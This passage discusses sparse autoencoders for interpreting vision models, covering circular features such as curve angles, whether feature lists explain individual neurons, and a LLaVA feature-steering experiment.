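Sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that each feature is a single direction that can be strong or weak. Heap and colleagues note that researchers now often think of features as low-dimensional subspaces instead, citing Engels and others (2024). A feature that is a two-dimensional subspace, or plane, needs two numbers to describe its state.

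The angle of a curve could be such a feature. Suppose that a layer represents the angle *θ* as a point on a circle:

$$(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$$

No single direction represents the angle, because each one is strongest at one particular angle and weaker on either side. If an autoencoder may use one feature at a time, it has to cover the circle with many directions. With *n* evenly spaced directions, the largest squared error is

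$$\sin^2\!\left(\frac{180^\circ}{n}\right)$$

The error is 14.6% with 8 directions, 3.8% with 16 and 1.0% with 32. Adding directions always reduces the error, so a larger dictionary will contain more "curve detectors" even though the layer has only one circular feature.

This gives us another way to interpret Gorton's missing curve detectors. They may be separate features that no neuron represented alone, as she suggests, or they may be further slices of a continuous range of angles. Both interpretations fit the finding that these features fill the gaps between known detectors. One could train autoencoders of increasing size and see whether the number of curve features levels off or keeps rising.

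On this circle, a neuron with the activation cos(*θ* − 30°) responds most to curves at 30 degrees, and that formula describes it completely. An autoencoder with 16 directions would instead describe the neuron as a list of 16 features with positive and negative weights. Each feature would have a clear name and a readable image, but the simple formula would be hard to see from the list.

### Does the list explain the neuron?

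Sparse autoencoders are trained to capture what a layer as a whole represents, and what they show about why a particular neuron activates is a by-product. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* objects that they only approximate the original network and don't help us understand individual neurons. The second claim seems too strong, since we do learn something about the double-curve neuron from Gorton's decomposition of it.

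A list of features explains a neuron well if it is short, its features are readable, and it predicts the neuron's activation on new images with little error. "Clocks or cauliflowers" meets the first two conditions for channel 1660, and the list leaves out little, because the split hardly changes the channel's total response. The optimised image was confusing only because it contained two things, which is easy to see from the two new images.

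Many lists would be much longer. One of Pach and colleagues' dictionaries for CLIP's last layer has 12,288 features, so each neuron in that layer has 12,288 weights. Only about 20 features are active for any one image, so the list can briefly explain why the neuron responded to a particular photograph, but it isn't a short description of the neuron as a whole. If most of the weights matter for some image, nobody could keep the list in mind and use it to predict the neuron's behaviour.

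None of these studies tested whether people given such a list predict a neuron's activation better than people who see only the photographs that activate it most strongly. Extending the forced-choice task to test this would be simple, but until someone does, the claim that features explain neurons rests mostly on examples.

In the longer cases, the method explains directions instead of a single neuron. That may be an improvement if the network's later layers respond to combinations of neurons, because the single neuron would then have been the wrong thing to explain. But one has to show that the directions affect the output, not just give them readable names.

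Pach and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind. They attached an autoencoder to the vision part of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They showed the model a blank white picture, raised 1,000 features one at a time, and asked what was in the picture. The similarity between the answers and the images that normally activate the feature rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, correct pairs of images and class names scored 0.283 and random pairs scored 0.185, so the rise was almost half the difference between them.

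The directions clearly influence what LLaVA outputs. However, the researchers don't report what happens when they raise single neurons in the same way, so the experiment doesn't show that directions work better than single neurons. It also set every chosen feature to 100, which may be far above its normal level, so the effect may not reflect what the feature does in ordinary use.
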